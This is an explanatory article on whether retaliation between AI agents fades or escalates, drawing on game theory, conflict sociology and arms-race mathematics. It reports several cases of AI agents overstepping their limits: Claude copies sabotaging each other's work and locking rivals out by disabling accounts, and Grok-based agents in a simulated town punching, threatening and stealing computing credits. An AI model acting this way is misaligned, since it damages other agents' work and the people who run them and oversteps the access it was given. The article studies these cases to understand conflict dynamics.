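# What makes conflicts between AI agents burn out rather than spiral

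## What counts as a conflict burning out, and what as a spiral?

A conflict between AI agents is an exchange of hostile acts between two or more programs that choose their own actions. A hostile act is anything that damages, blocks or takes from the other side, such as deleting its files, shutting down its processes, defecting on it in a game or firing on it in a simulated war. When each side retaliates for the other's last act, the exchange is a retaliation loop. The loop is a spiral if the acts become more frequent or more severe with each round, and a standing feud if retaliation neither grows nor fades. It burns out if the acts become rarer or milder until they stop, without either side disabling the other.

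Researchers studied such loops long before language models existed, mostly in human wars and simple mathematical games, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. Language models are a newer kind of participant.

### Agents that get in each other's way

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it, chooses actions. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a system that uses a language model to reason through problems, plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or restart a server. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. This cycle can run for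 hours without human involvement.

An AI agent's context window holds everything its model can read at a given moment, which includes instructions from whoever set the agent up, descriptions of its tools, documents it has fetched, and the history of messages and results. The window has a limited size, and Anthropic reports that models recall its contents less accurately as it fills. Developers therefore have the model summarise the history when space runs short and continue from the summary, or let it keep notes in files outside the window and read them later. An agent can only retaliate for an act that has left some trace in its window, summary or notes, so developers' decisions about what to keep partly determine how long the act can affect its choices.

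Two agents can obstruct each other even if nobody told either one to do harm. Suppose one has orders to keep a website running on its old database and another has orders to move it to a new database. The second agent switches the site over. The first detects a fault and switches it back, and the second then finds its work undone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a collision of this sort that was set up deliberately. Three copies of Claude, each unaware of the others, had orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and sabotage followed.

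Agents can also get into trouble without contradictory orders. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 computer tasks in which fellow agents report outdated facts, issue contradictory instructions or compete over shared files and permissions. In one example, an agent relies on old stored data, reports that a software release has succeeded and urges its colleague to send users to it, while live monitoring shows the release failing. Even the strongest of the 15 models tested failed more than 58% of the closing actions. Models often failed because they forgot to release a shared lock, a marker that keeps other programs out of a resource while one is using it. The tasks test whether an agent can sort out a contradiction, not whether it retaliates, but a forgotten lock is a plausible way for a conflict to start. An agent that finds a file locked cannot easily tell whether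 the other agent forgot to release it or is blocking access on purpose. It would be committing the first plainly hostile act if it responded by cutting off the other agent's access.

### A feud from one mistake

Game theorists model this kind of situation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores more in that round whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Theorists usually add the condition that steady cooperation must score higher than taking turns exploiting each other, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) explains in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*. Here it does, since each player gets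 3 points a round by cooperating and would average 2.5 by taking turns.

Over many rounds the calculation changes, because a player can reward or punish what the other did before. Tit for tat does this by cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Axelrod invited people to submit programs to a tournament of the repeated game, and tit for tat won. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* recounts that it was the simplest of the 14 entries. If future rounds matter enough, no strategy does better against tit for tat than tit for tat itself. With the payoffs above, Axelrod's formula requires each round to count for at least two thirds as much as the one before it.

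That result assumes that players carry out and observe every move correctly. Noise refers to errors that turn an intended cooperative act into a hostile one, or make it look like one. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar's *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* gives the example of an e-mail that goes unanswered because a local network has broken down. In their experiments, people cooperated less under noise when their partner followed strict tit for tat.

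An example with two tit-for-tat players, A and B, shows why. A's rule calls for cooperation on the first move, but A defects by mistake.

| Round | Player A | Player B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects (by mistake) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
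| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

Every move after the first follows the rule exactly, and each player finishes with 15 points instead of the 18 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. Axelrod writes that a single mistaken defection "can echo indefinitely". Tit for tat can't stop the echo because each move depends only on the previous one, and by round 3 neither player has any record that the trouble began with a slip. The result is a standing feud that neither strategy would have started. Its response gain, the size of a reply divided by the size of the act it answers, is exactly 1.

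The same slip lowers both players' scores more when one of them follows a harsher rule. Suppose B plays Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player first defects and then never cooperates again. B defects from round 2 onwards. A, still playing tit for tat, cooperates in round 2 and defects from round 3. After six rounds, each has 9 points. Hostile acts have risen from one a round to two, but the conflict can't escalate further because each player has only one move per round and the game has only one size of defection. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore useful for studying feuds but poorly suited to studying spirals, which require a choice of milder and harsher acts.

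One run of *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated town of language-model agents, could be classed as a spiral or as a standing feud. Its agents were built on Grok, xAI's model. One agent punched another within hours of the start, and the second punched back. Little more than an hour later, a third agent was threatening the second and stealing its computing credits, and by the end of the first day five agents had committed violations. That day looks like a spiral, at least in the number of agents involved. Chains of punching, intimidation and theft then continued for the full run, which is closer to a standing feud.

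### How hostility stops

Hostility can fade, with replies growing weaker or rarer until they stop. It can end in a truce, when all sides agree to stop or accept some way of deciding the matter. One side can give up and stop answering, or one side can end the conflict by force, removing the other's ability to act. Anthropic classified the endings of its coding conflicts similarly. It counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, for instance by disabling their accounts, as passivity if all but one refused to continue, and as a truce if all agreed to a resolution. It classified the remaining runs as "not settled".

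A conflict that fades has burned out in the full sense. A conflict also burns out when one agent gives up, provided that agent still had the accounts and tools to continue. A conflict settled by force has not burned out, even if the system is quiet afterwards, because a locked-out agent might resume its attacks as soon as someone restored its access.

It makes sense to count truces separately from conflicts that burn out. For many practical purposes a truce is just as good, because the hostile acts stop and both sides keep the ability to act. But the acts may have been as severe as ever until the agreement, and an agreement usually depends on communication rather than on a forgiving or weakened response. A single conflict can also move from one category to another. In some of Anthropic's runs, an agent ended the fighting with a lockout, then reversed it, and the conflict finished in a truce.

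Researchers on war have had to draw similar lines. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz, 2021) lists six endings for armed conflicts: a peace agreement, a ceasefire, victory for the government, victory for the rebels, the disappearance of one of the parties, and "low activity". The last covers conflicts that continue with fewer than 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. The dataset does not record why deaths fell. The rebels may have suffered heavy losses, be exploring talks, or be fighting one another. The dataset lists "low activity" as the 2003 ending for the GIA, an Algerian rebel group, although the group carried out occasional attacks in the next two years and, by 2010, its remaining members had joined another group that was still fighting.

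Quiet of this kind often doesn't last. Joakim Kreutz's 2015 briefing paper for the German development institute IDOS covers 357 endings of civil-war fighting between 1946 and 2012. The largest group, 41%, had no clear outcome. Only 31% of that group stayed peaceful for ten years, against 47% after ceasefires, 48% after peace agreements and 61% after military victories. The wars that ended in victory had lasted around six months and those that ended in peace agreements almost five years, so the groups were very different before they ended, and the higher figure for victories is not by itself an argument for force. In *How Should We Understand Patterns of Recurring Conflict?*, Jarland, Nygård and colleagues (2020) found that about half of all conflict episodes have recurred, and they name unaddressed grievances as an obstacle to lasting peace.

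There is no reason to expect the same percentages among AI agents, but their disputes can also be hidden. Two agents with contradictory instructions may stop fighting because one has moved on to another task, or because a summary has left out the record of their conflict. The instructions still contradict each other, and the next attempt to carry them out can restart the conflict. An observer can therefore establish that a conflict has burned out, meaning that the hostile acts have died away, without knowing whether anyone has resolved the underlying dispute.

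### Candidate features, and how to test them

Four features of an agent might make its conflicts more likely to burn out. Forgiveness is being willing to cooperate again after punishing a defection. It differs from what Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber call leniency, which means not retaliating for a first defection. Memory is how much of the past an agent can see when it decides, whether as a number of rounds or as text in its context window. Damping is anything that makes a response weaker than the act that provoked it, or makes hostility fade with time, as a delay before responding might. An attention limit is a cap on how many events, opponents or actions the agent can handle in a given time.

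Testing whether a conflict burns out or spirals requires a provocation, because agents that never quarrel reveal little about how quarrels end. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a simple test of this kind. Each agent picks a number every round, and a higher number is more aggressive. In round 6, the experimenters set one agent's number to 5.625 as a betrayal, and the other agent replied with 5.0. In round 7, they lowered the first agent's number to 2.5 as a conciliatory gesture, and the other agent came down to 3.75. Cooperation returned quickly, but because the gesture came only one round after the betrayal, the test shows how the agent responds to conciliation and not whether its hostility would have faded without it.

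An experimenter has to leave the agents alone for long enough to see whether a conflict burns out. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), a mathematical model of parties that both cooperate and compete, gives an idea of how long that takes. The model inserts one isolated defection at period 10 and tracks the recovery of cooperation. When the parties' memory covers one period, negative replies stop within two periods. When it covers ten, recovery takes until period 29. Someone who stopped watching at period 15 might well have mistaken the second case for a lasting feud.

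Finally, the experimenter needs a record of hostile acts over time, which the agents' messages can't replace. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language-model agents played the prisoner's dilemma and could apologise to each other. In one condition without memory, an agent running on a Mistral model apologised every time it cooperated and the other agent defected. All 30 trials ended in mutual defection, even though both agents had apologised. Judging by the messages alone, the agents would have seemed to reconcile. The record should also grade the acts by severity, because fewer but worse attacks don't show that a conflict is burning out. It should also show whether each side could still act, so that a conflict that stopped because one side was locked out isn't mistaken for one that faded.

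## Why do human conflicts lose force, and would software agents tire in the same way?

Bartos and Wehr point out in *Escalation and Deescalation* that classical sociologists wrote a good deal about why conflicts start but little about how they develop. The American sociologist Randall Collins took up that neglected question in *C-Escalation and D-Escalation* (2012), which describes the feedback loops that escalate a conflict and the processes that bring it down. The C stands for "counter", because each side escalates in answer to the other, and D-escalation means de-escalation. A revised version of the theory opens his *Explosive Conflict* (2022).

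On this account, people stop fighting mainly because they lose enthusiasm, run short of supplies or lose their allies. A program has no enthusiasm to lose, though it can run out of money and its owner can switch it off. Whether a feud between agents would end on its own depends partly on which of the limits on human conflict have a working equivalent in software.

### How a conflict feeds itself

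The first loop connects conflict with group solidarity. People come to feel that they belong together when they gather, pay attention to the same thing and share an emotion, as at a religious service or a political rally. An outside threat gives them a reason to gather, an enemy to watch, and anger and fear to share. The group becomes more confident and more willing to make sacrifices. Collins argues that it also becomes more sensitive to threats, so solidarity leads to further conflict, which raises solidarity again.

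Atrocities drive a second loop. These are acts by the opponent that a group finds especially hurtful and evil, and they make people feel that they must punish the other side as a matter of principle. The loop can start with words alone, because people remember an opponent's worst insults and repeat them to each other. Later, people tell stories of what the enemy has done, some true and some exaggerated, and at the height of a conflict nobody cares much which are true.

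Real atrocities happen too, which Collins attributes to people being bad at violence. In most photographs of fights, people look tense and frightened, including the attackers. At high heart rates people lose fine control of their fingers and see less clearly, so they miss, or hit bystanders or their own side. Those who get past their fear usually do so by attacking someone weaker or isolated, which the victim's side regards as an outrage. Blows that land on the wrong person by accident resemble noise in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other side responds to them as if they were deliberate.

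Atrocities lead to polarization, in which each side sees itself as wholly good and the other as wholly evil. Collins gives an example from October 2000, when a Palestinian crowd killed Israeli soldiers who had driven into the funeral of a boy killed by Israeli troops the day before. The crowd cheered the killings as justice, while Israelis saw them as an atrocity. When both sides judge violence this way, each is likely to respond with more than the other thinks it deserved, which pushes the response gain above 1. Polarization also stops people from noticing that they can't win. According to Collins, violence alone doesn't cause polarization, because carefully arranged duels between equals don't set off revenge.

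In the third loop, each side looks for allies, pressures neutrals to pick a side, and collects money and weapons. Since both sides go through the same loops, the winner is the one that escalates faster or settles the conflict by force, destroying the other's organisation and supplies.

### What brings it down

Some conflicts lose force before serious violence happens. In a blog post about nuclear war, Sociological Eye's *North Korea* (2017), Collins collected research on threatened fights and found that most come to nothing. According to the sociologist Anne Nassauer's work on protests, mainly in the United States and Germany, 92–98% are peaceful. When violence does break out, it typically starts one to three hours into the protest. If that period passes quietly, both sides begin to relax.

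Quarrels between two evenly matched people are even shorter. They shout the same insults over and over without listening, and usually get bored within 60 seconds. Collins advises copying whatever the other person does, without adding to it, until boredom sets in. This is close to tit for tat, but two tit-for-tat programs can keep a feud going for as long as the game lasts, while two people following much the same rule soon walk away. Something other than the rule must therefore end the human quarrel, and on Collins's account it is fatigue.

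*C-Escalation and D-Escalation* gives several reasons why larger conflicts lose force. Both sides fail to maintain the conditions for solidarity, can't overcome their fear of confrontation, and use up their material resources. The feeling of solidarity fades unless people repeat the gatherings that produced it. Enthusiasm explodes, plateaus and gradually declines, which Collins calls emotional burnout.

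Allies then begin to leave, which gives a third party the chance to arrange a settlement. If neither side is winning, each tends to split into hard-liners who want victory and a peace faction willing to negotiate. The ideals that roused people at the start now make negotiation harder, because a leader who has spent months calling the enemy evil will find it awkward to explain why it is time to bargain.

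### How much the time estimates can bear

Collins estimates that popular enthusiasm lasts about three months. The figure comes largely from a study of the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Social Solidarity as an Effect of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (Schneier, 2011) reprints the study's abstract. After a few days of shock, people took one or two weeks to settle on standard ways of showing solidarity. Solidarity then stayed high for two to three months and declined towards normal over six to nine months. Part of the evidence was a count of how many people put out flags. Observing behaviour was sensible because large majorities vaguely claimed to have joined in, but only minorities actually had.

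Egypt's 2011 uprising went faster. In the interview *Violence has its own time-zone*, Collins and Hartmann discuss how soldiers joined the protesters on day 7 and President Mubarak resigned on day 18. After seven weeks, men had begun attacking women at the demonstrations, and Muslims and Christians were demonstrating in different parts of the city. Collins followed such events day by day through newspaper clippings, but admits that researchers need many more comparisons to explain why some conflicts last longer than others.

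The three-month figure is also limited because it measures solidarity, not hostile acts. By Collins's own chronology, the United States invaded Iraq 18 months after September 11, long after the flags had come down. Enthusiasm can therefore fade while the fighting continues. An army has paid soldiers, a budget and a chain of command, which keep working after the public loses interest.

Conflicts that last for decades are hard to explain as a single rise and decline. The killings of October 2000 were part of a conflict that was already more than fifty years old, and in which violence could return after months of quiet. Bartos and Wehr begin their chapter with another incident from it, in which an Israeli jeep that had patrolled Hebron for months without trouble met a crowd throwing stones, and the soldiers opened fire.

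Collins (2017), in *Two violent trajectories on the micro-macro continuum*, explains long wars by separating conflicts concentrated in one place, where one side can lose its nerve and collapse within days, from conflicts spread over a large territory. In a dispersed war, such as Syria's after 2011, a collapse in one city does not settle the fighting elsewhere. Guerrillas hide among civilians, attacks on them kill civilians, and each new atrocity brings in recruits. Foreign governments send weapons to the faction they favour, so local exhaustion no longer stops the fighting.

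This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. A short conflict counts as a tipping point or as burnout, and a long one as attrition, so almost any duration fits the theory after the fact. Predicting which course a new conflict will take would require measuring concentration and outside support early on.

Díaz Pabón and Duyvesteyn (2023), in *Civil Wars*, dispute the idea that conflicts escalate through a series of stages and then de-escalate back through them. They point out that some wars end at the height of their violence. They also count at least seven dimensions along which a conflict can escalate, including the number of actors, their demands, their choice of targets and the area affected. A war can escalate along one dimension while de-escalating along another, so the idea of a single level of hostility that peaks and declines may be misleading. The same problem could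 arise with agents, for instance if two of them attacked each other less often but began to delete backups instead of temporary files.

Fighting can also create new reasons to continue. War deepens hatred, and people who want to punish a sworn enemy find any concession painful, even a profitable one. Sticher (2021) writes of such "costly concessions" in *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts*. Hatred can therefore prevent the settlement that bargaining theorists often assume both sides will reach once war has taught them how strong they are. It can also grow alongside exhaustion, and exhaustion may not outweigh it.

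### A simulated war with no way to stop

Collins also has a theory of how armies win battles, and this one has been turned into a computer model, though the model does not test de-escalation. *A Dynamic Theory of Battle Victory and Defeat* (Collins, 2010) describes two paths to victory. Material resources give an army firepower, which causes casualties. Morale, which here includes confidence, discipline and coordination, lets an army manoeuvre well enough to break up the enemy's organisation. Collins considers organisational breakdown the more important cause of defeat, since armies suffer most of their casualties after it happens.

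*War Games* (Fletcher, Apkarian and colleagues, 2011) models war as a set of linked equations and reports 750 simulated wars, 30 for each of 25 versions of the model. An army wins a battle if it is more than twice as cohesive as its opponent or inflicts six times as many casualties as it suffers. It wins the war by getting ten battles ahead or by reaching a six-to-one advantage in total losses. Victories and losses feed back into morale and resources, so a small early lead tends to grow.

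Between identical armies, wars decided by battles lasted 30.9 time steps on average, and wars decided by attrition lasted 37.8. Morale seemed to matter more at the beginning and materials later. This was clearest in runs loosely based on the American Civil War, in which the South started with twice the North's morale, and the North had either three times the South's troops and equipment or three times its rate of resupply. Southern victories took 14.5 steps on average and Northern ones 35.4. All the Northern victories came through attrition, but the North won only 26.7% of the time with the larger starting army and 46.7% with the better resupply. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that the theory may give morale too much weight.

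The paper's statistical case for morale is weaker than it looks. Organisational breakdown predicted battle victories far better than casualties did, with a coefficient of 20.4 against 2.4, but this result is partly built into the model, which counts a two-to-one lead in cohesion as a victory. The paper also calculates that casualties become equally important after about 15 steps, by adding 1.2 for every step. But the variables were standardised, so 1.2 is the change per standard deviation of time, not per step.

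Without random events, two identical armies in the simulation fight forever, because neither gains an advantage and the model has no other way for a war to end. The armies never tire of the war, negotiate or go home. Random events shorten the wars, but only because luck gives one side a lead that grows into victory. The simulation therefore suggests that wearing each other down is not enough to make a conflict fade if the two sides are evenly matched, get fresh supplies and have no reason to stop.

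### Which brakes would a program have?

All of Collins's evidence on de-escalation comes from people, so any comparison with software agents is an inference from the mechanisms that slow human conflicts. Collins does speculate about machines at war in *Explosive Conflict*. Hartmann (2023), reviewing the book in *Wenn Gewalt (k)ein Ende findet*, quotes Collins's hypothesis that the efficiency and morale of human repair technicians will decide most battles between robots, but finds these chapters speculative and less convincing than the historical ones. Software agents still seem to depend on people in a similar way, because they need people to pay for their computing and to restore their access when something breaks.

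Fear of confrontation has no direct counterpart in software agents. An agent that deletes another's files has no racing heart and doesn't face its victim. Even among people, this fear is a weaker restraint at a distance, and Collins lists remote attack as one way around it. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful acts or make it ask permission first, which could stop a conflict as early as fear stops a bar fight. But people feel fear in every fight, whereas a model's refusal depends on recognising the act as harmful, so an agent that thinks it is repairing a fault may not hesitate.

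Boredom and emotional burnout are missing too, at least in their human form. A language model doesn't change between one command and the next unless someone retrains it, so its hundredth act of retaliation is no more tiring than its first. It may still act weary, because models learn from human writing, which includes many people who are sick of fighting. A long record of pointless reversals in the context window might lead a model to propose stopping or to give up. But this weariness depends on the text the agent can see, so a fresh copy started without that text would have none. In *Emergence World*, chains of violence lasted for the full Grok-based run, as one would expect from agents that don't tire, though a single run is weak evidence.

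It is less clear whether agents would have anything like human solidarity. Two lone agents have no group to rally, but a team of agents could share a file listing what another team had done to it, which might strengthen solidarity as gossip about atrocities does among people. People have to keep meeting and retelling such stories or the feeling fades. A file stays the same until someone edits or deletes it, so a team could read the grievance in its original words months later.

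Of the reasons human conflicts lose force, exhausted resources have the closest equivalent in software agents, because developers can limit an agent's spending, running time or number of commands. But a fixed limit usually ends a conflict abruptly instead of weakening it gradually. If two agents may each issue 1,000 commands and use them all to undo each other's work, the last command does as much damage as the first. Because the agents stopped only when they ran out of commands, the conflict could resume when their owners allow more, much as foreign weapons prolong a civil war. For a shrinking budget to make an agent retaliate less, the agent would have to weigh how much each reply uses against what it still needs for its real task.

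If only one agent runs out of budget, the other wins by attrition, as the North did in the simulation. Losing access also stops an agent without resolving its conflict.

That leaves allies, factions and outsiders, which in practice mostly means the human owners. A single agent is unlikely to split into hard-liners and negotiators, but the company running it might, with one manager wanting the disputed server back and another worried about the cost. Owners get tired and embarrassed, and they can phone each other. But they can also take offence, and an owner who reads that a competitor's agent has wiped a database may well decide to escalate. That would bring back the feedback loops that escalate human conflicts along with the restraints that calm them.

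Owners are also slow to react. The people Collins described shouting at each other got bored and stopped in under a minute, while governments took weeks or months to change course. Two agents that each committed one hostile act per second would complete 3,600 rounds in the first hour, quite possibly before anyone had looked at a log.

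## When does retaliation die out in a mathematical model?

Two agents that trade a hostile act every second can do each other enormous damage in an hour or almost none, depending on how severe each reply is compared with the act it answers. In the simplest model, each agent has a fixed response gain, so an agent with a gain of 0.8 always answers an act of severity 10 with one of severity 8.

Suppose agent A has a gain of 1.1, so it answers each act with one 1.1 times as severe, and agent B has a gain of 0.8. If A starts with an act of severity 10, B replies with 8, A with 8.8, B with 7.04 and A with 7.74. Each exchange, meaning one reply from each agent, multiplies the severity by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. A's acts therefore get 12% milder each time, even though A always overreacts to B. Severity halves about every five and a half exchanges and falls to about 1% of its starting level after 36.

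Hostility therefore fades if the product of the two gains is below 1 and spirals if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the feud continues at the same level, as with the two tit-for-tat players. An agent that responds mildly can offset one that escalates, but only if its gain is low enough. If A's gain is 1.1, B has to keep its own below 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gain of 0.95, B would still answer every act with a milder one, but the product would be 1.045 and the conflict would grow by 4.5% with each exchange.

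Conflicts that burn out can differ greatly in total severity. With gains of 1.1 and 0.8, the severities of all acts by both agents add up to 150. If B's gain rises to 0.9, the product of the gains is 0.99, still below 1, but the total is 1,900. In the model, the acts keep shrinking but never reach zero, so an actual conflict would end only when an act was too small for the other agent to notice or bother with.

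### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In 2011, two sellers on Amazon had a combined gain above 1. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes the episode, which the biologist Michael Eisen followed day by day after a researcher in his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91.

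Eisen worked out the two sellers' rules from their prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a margin.

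The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose nearly 27% a day and doubled about every three days. Profnath's multiplier was below 1, but its 0.17% undercut barely offset bordeebook's 27% markup. Prices would have fallen only if profnath had charged less than 79% of bordeebook's price.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), a retelling on the academic publishing blog *The Scholarly Kitchen*, attributes the drop to profnath noticing the price. So a person ended the spiral, and bordeebook's rule apparently stayed the same. If profnath had gone back to its old rule, prices would have returned to the peak in about 51 days.

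High prices aren't hostile acts, and neither program was designed to hurt the other. The case is still useful because each rule looks harmless on its own. Seeing the problem requires multiplying the two numbers, and neither seller had reason to know the other's.

### Why a safe gain for two agents can be dangerous for three

With more than two agents, each may respond to the hostility of all the others. Suppose each of n identical agents responds with g times the total hostility the others showed in the previous round, where g is the gain. Each act then draws a reply from n − 1 agents, so the group's total hostility is multiplied by g × (n − 1) each round. It fades only if g × (n − 1) is below 1.

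With a gain of 0.6, retaliation between two agents dies out, with an act of 10 leading to acts of 6, 3.6 and 2.16. If a third agent with the same gain joins, the first act draws two replies of 6, totaling 12, and the totals in the next two rounds are 14.4 and 17.28. Retaliation grows even though no agent has become more aggressive. For it to die out, three agents need a gain below 0.5, eleven need one below 0.1, and a hundred need one below about 0.0101.

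The same condition applies to mobile phones that share a network. *Asymptotic Stability and Decay Rates of Homogeneous Positive Systems* (Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson, 2014) gives an equation for the transmitting power of n phones, in which each phone's power falls on its own but rises with the power of the others. When all phones respond equally strongly, their power settles down only if the strength of the response times n − 1 is below 1.

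The condition assumes that every agent responds to every act, either because agents retaliate even for acts against others or because each act affects everyone, as it might on a shared server. If each act affects only one agent, and that agent alone retaliates, only against the attacker, each quarrel stays between two agents and retaliation with a gain of 0.6 dies out in a group of any size. A developer could therefore calm a large group by making sure that agents respond only to acts against themselves, without making any agent milder.

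### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, published the best-known model of this kind in 1919. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations for two countries with arms levels x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The reaction terms, ky and lx, make each country arm faster the more arms the other has. The fatigue terms, −ax and −by, slow each country's growth in arms as its own arsenal becomes larger and more expensive. The constants g and h are grievances, which push each country to arm regardless of what the other does.

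The model can be described in terms of response gains. If y stays fixed, the first country stops adding arms once x reaches (k/a)y + g/a. Its gain is therefore k/a, its reaction term divided by its fatigue term, and the other country's gain is l/b. The arms race settles down if the product of the two gains is below 1, which happens when the product of the reaction terms, kl, is smaller than the product of the fatigue terms, ab. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues reach the same condition in *A critique of the Richardson equations* by solving the equations for the rates at which a disturbance grows or shrinks.

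Hostility can stop growing without dying out. When ab is larger than kl, x settles at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y at (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). With gains of 1.1 and 0.8 again, and both fatigue terms and both grievances equal to 1, the two countries settle at 17.5 and 15, whereas each would settle at 1 if neither reacted to the other. The race is stable, but hostility stays high. It disappears only if the grievances do. Two agents with contradictory orders about a database have a grievance that lasts as long as the orders, so mild reactions alone would limit their conflict without ending it.

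When kl is larger than ab, arms grow exponentially and nothing in the equations stops the growth. Richardson took unlimited growth to mean war. Diehl (2020), in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War*, recounts that a critic, Professor Piaggio, thought bankruptcy was a more natural interpretation. Piaggio's interpretation is plausible for software agents with a spending limit.

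Beckmann and colleagues also consider the case where each side reacts to changes in the other's hostility instead of its level. Both sides then return to their normal levels as long as the product of the two reaction terms is below 1, however weak their fatigue. A side that reacts little can again make up for one that reacts strongly. This version suits an agent that gets used to a constant nuisance and responds only when it gets worse.

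Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable, which is another form of the n-agent condition. For three identical parties to be stable, the equations in Beckmann and colleagues' paper require fatigue to be more than twice as strong as reaction. The paper states that fatigue only has to exceed reaction, but that is the condition for two parties, and the example it presents as stable lies exactly on the border between stability and instability.

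A third party can also limit escalation. Beckmann and colleagues model a peacekeeper whose involvement grows with the conflict and reduces both rivals' hostility. In their example, each rival's reaction term is 0.1 and its fatigue term is 0.05, so the two alone would escalate without limit. With the peacekeeper, hostility rises and falls in endless cycles, which is an improvement, but the conflict still doesn't burn out.

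### What a delay changes

Making agents wait before they respond can slow a spiral without stopping it. Under their old rules, the Amazon programs would have needed about 51 exchanges to climb from the reset prices back to the peak. That would have taken about 51 days at one exchange a day, or just over two days at one an hour. Slower repricing would have given the sellers more time to notice, but prices would still have risen by 27% per exchange.

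The same is true of Richardson's equations if each side reacts to the other after a delay. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues prove this for a broad class of systems in which no quantity can become negative and a rise in one never pushes another down. Such a system settles down with delays if and only if it settles down without them. The delays can vary and even grow without limit, as long as old information eventually drops out of use. Delay doesn't move the border between fading and growing because hostility is constant there, so an agent that sees the level an hour late sees the same number.

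A delay slows both the growth and the decline of hostility. Suppose two agents are identical, and one unit of time is how long an agent's hostility takes to fall by 63% if nobody provokes it. With a gain of 1.2, hostility doubles every 3.5 units if there is no delay, and about every 23 units if each agent sees the other's acts 5 units late. With a gain of 0.8, hostility halves every 3.5 units without the delay and about every 19 units with it. A delay therefore gives people more time to stop a spiral, but it also prolongs a conflict that would have burned out anyway.

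A second paper by Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson (2014), *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays*, extends the result to reactions that level off as provocation grows. It also allows each agent to see each of the others with a different delay.

All this assumes that an agent knows its own current state. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version in which fatigue is late too, so that each side cuts back according to how many arms it used to have. Fatigue that outweighs reaction is then no longer enough. The delay must also be shorter than

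π/(4D) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)], where D = ab − kl.

In the example, the fatigue terms a and b are 2 and 1, and the reaction terms k and l are 3 and 0.25. The product of the fatigue terms (2) is larger than the product of the reaction terms (0.75), so the race settles if there is no delay. With a delay longer than π/5, or about 0.63 time units, it swings up and down ever more widely. An earlier analysis by Hill had put this limit three times too high. The swings come from overcorrection. A side that cuts back because of last month's arsenal keeps cutting after it has disarmed, and then has to build up again.

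Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That conclusion depends on the delay in the fatigue term and does not hold for delays in observing the opponent. Outdated information about the opponent only slows things down, but an agent that acts on outdated information about its own spending or attacks can destabilise a conflict that would otherwise settle.

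### When each act triggers more acts

Hostility can also grow when acts become more numerous rather than more severe, for instance if an agent that loses one file responds by deleting three of equal value. Statisticians describe such chains with self-exciting models, for which Alan Hawkes laid the groundwork in 1971. In these models, one event temporarily makes further events more likely. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (2020) explains the models as family trees, in which a background event occurs for outside reasons and triggers other events, its offspring, which can have offspring of their own.

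If each act triggers m further acts on average, one background act leads to m replies, then m² replies to those, and so on. When m is below 1, the whole cluster averages 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) acts, which is 2 if m is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. When m is above 1, a cluster can go on forever.

Retaliation can still die out when m is above 1, because m is only the average number of replies to each act. Suppose the number of replies varies at random, following a Poisson distribution (a common choice for such counts) with an average of 1.2. About 69% of the clusters that begin with a single act still die out, because early acts happen to go unanswered. An experimenter who watches three conflicts between agents burn out has therefore learned little about whether m is below 1, and a fourth conflict might not stop.

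*Nonlinear Hawkes Processes* (2013) cites studies by Mohler and colleagues and by Egesdal and colleagues that modelled attacks between pairs of gangs in this way, but it reports no estimates from them. *Statistical physics of crime* (2014) describes the same approach applied to civilian deaths in Iraq between 2003 and 2007, where bombings and other attacks set off further violence.

*Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016) gives numbers for shootings in general, not just those between gangs. Its model attributes 87% of shootings to background causes and 13% to earlier shootings. The second figure is close to the 14% of homicides that research on motives had classed as retaliatory. In a steady process, the share of triggered events equals m, so m is about 0.13 and an average cluster has 1.15 shootings. Although these acts were extremely severe, they didn't spiral because most of them triggered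 no further shootings.

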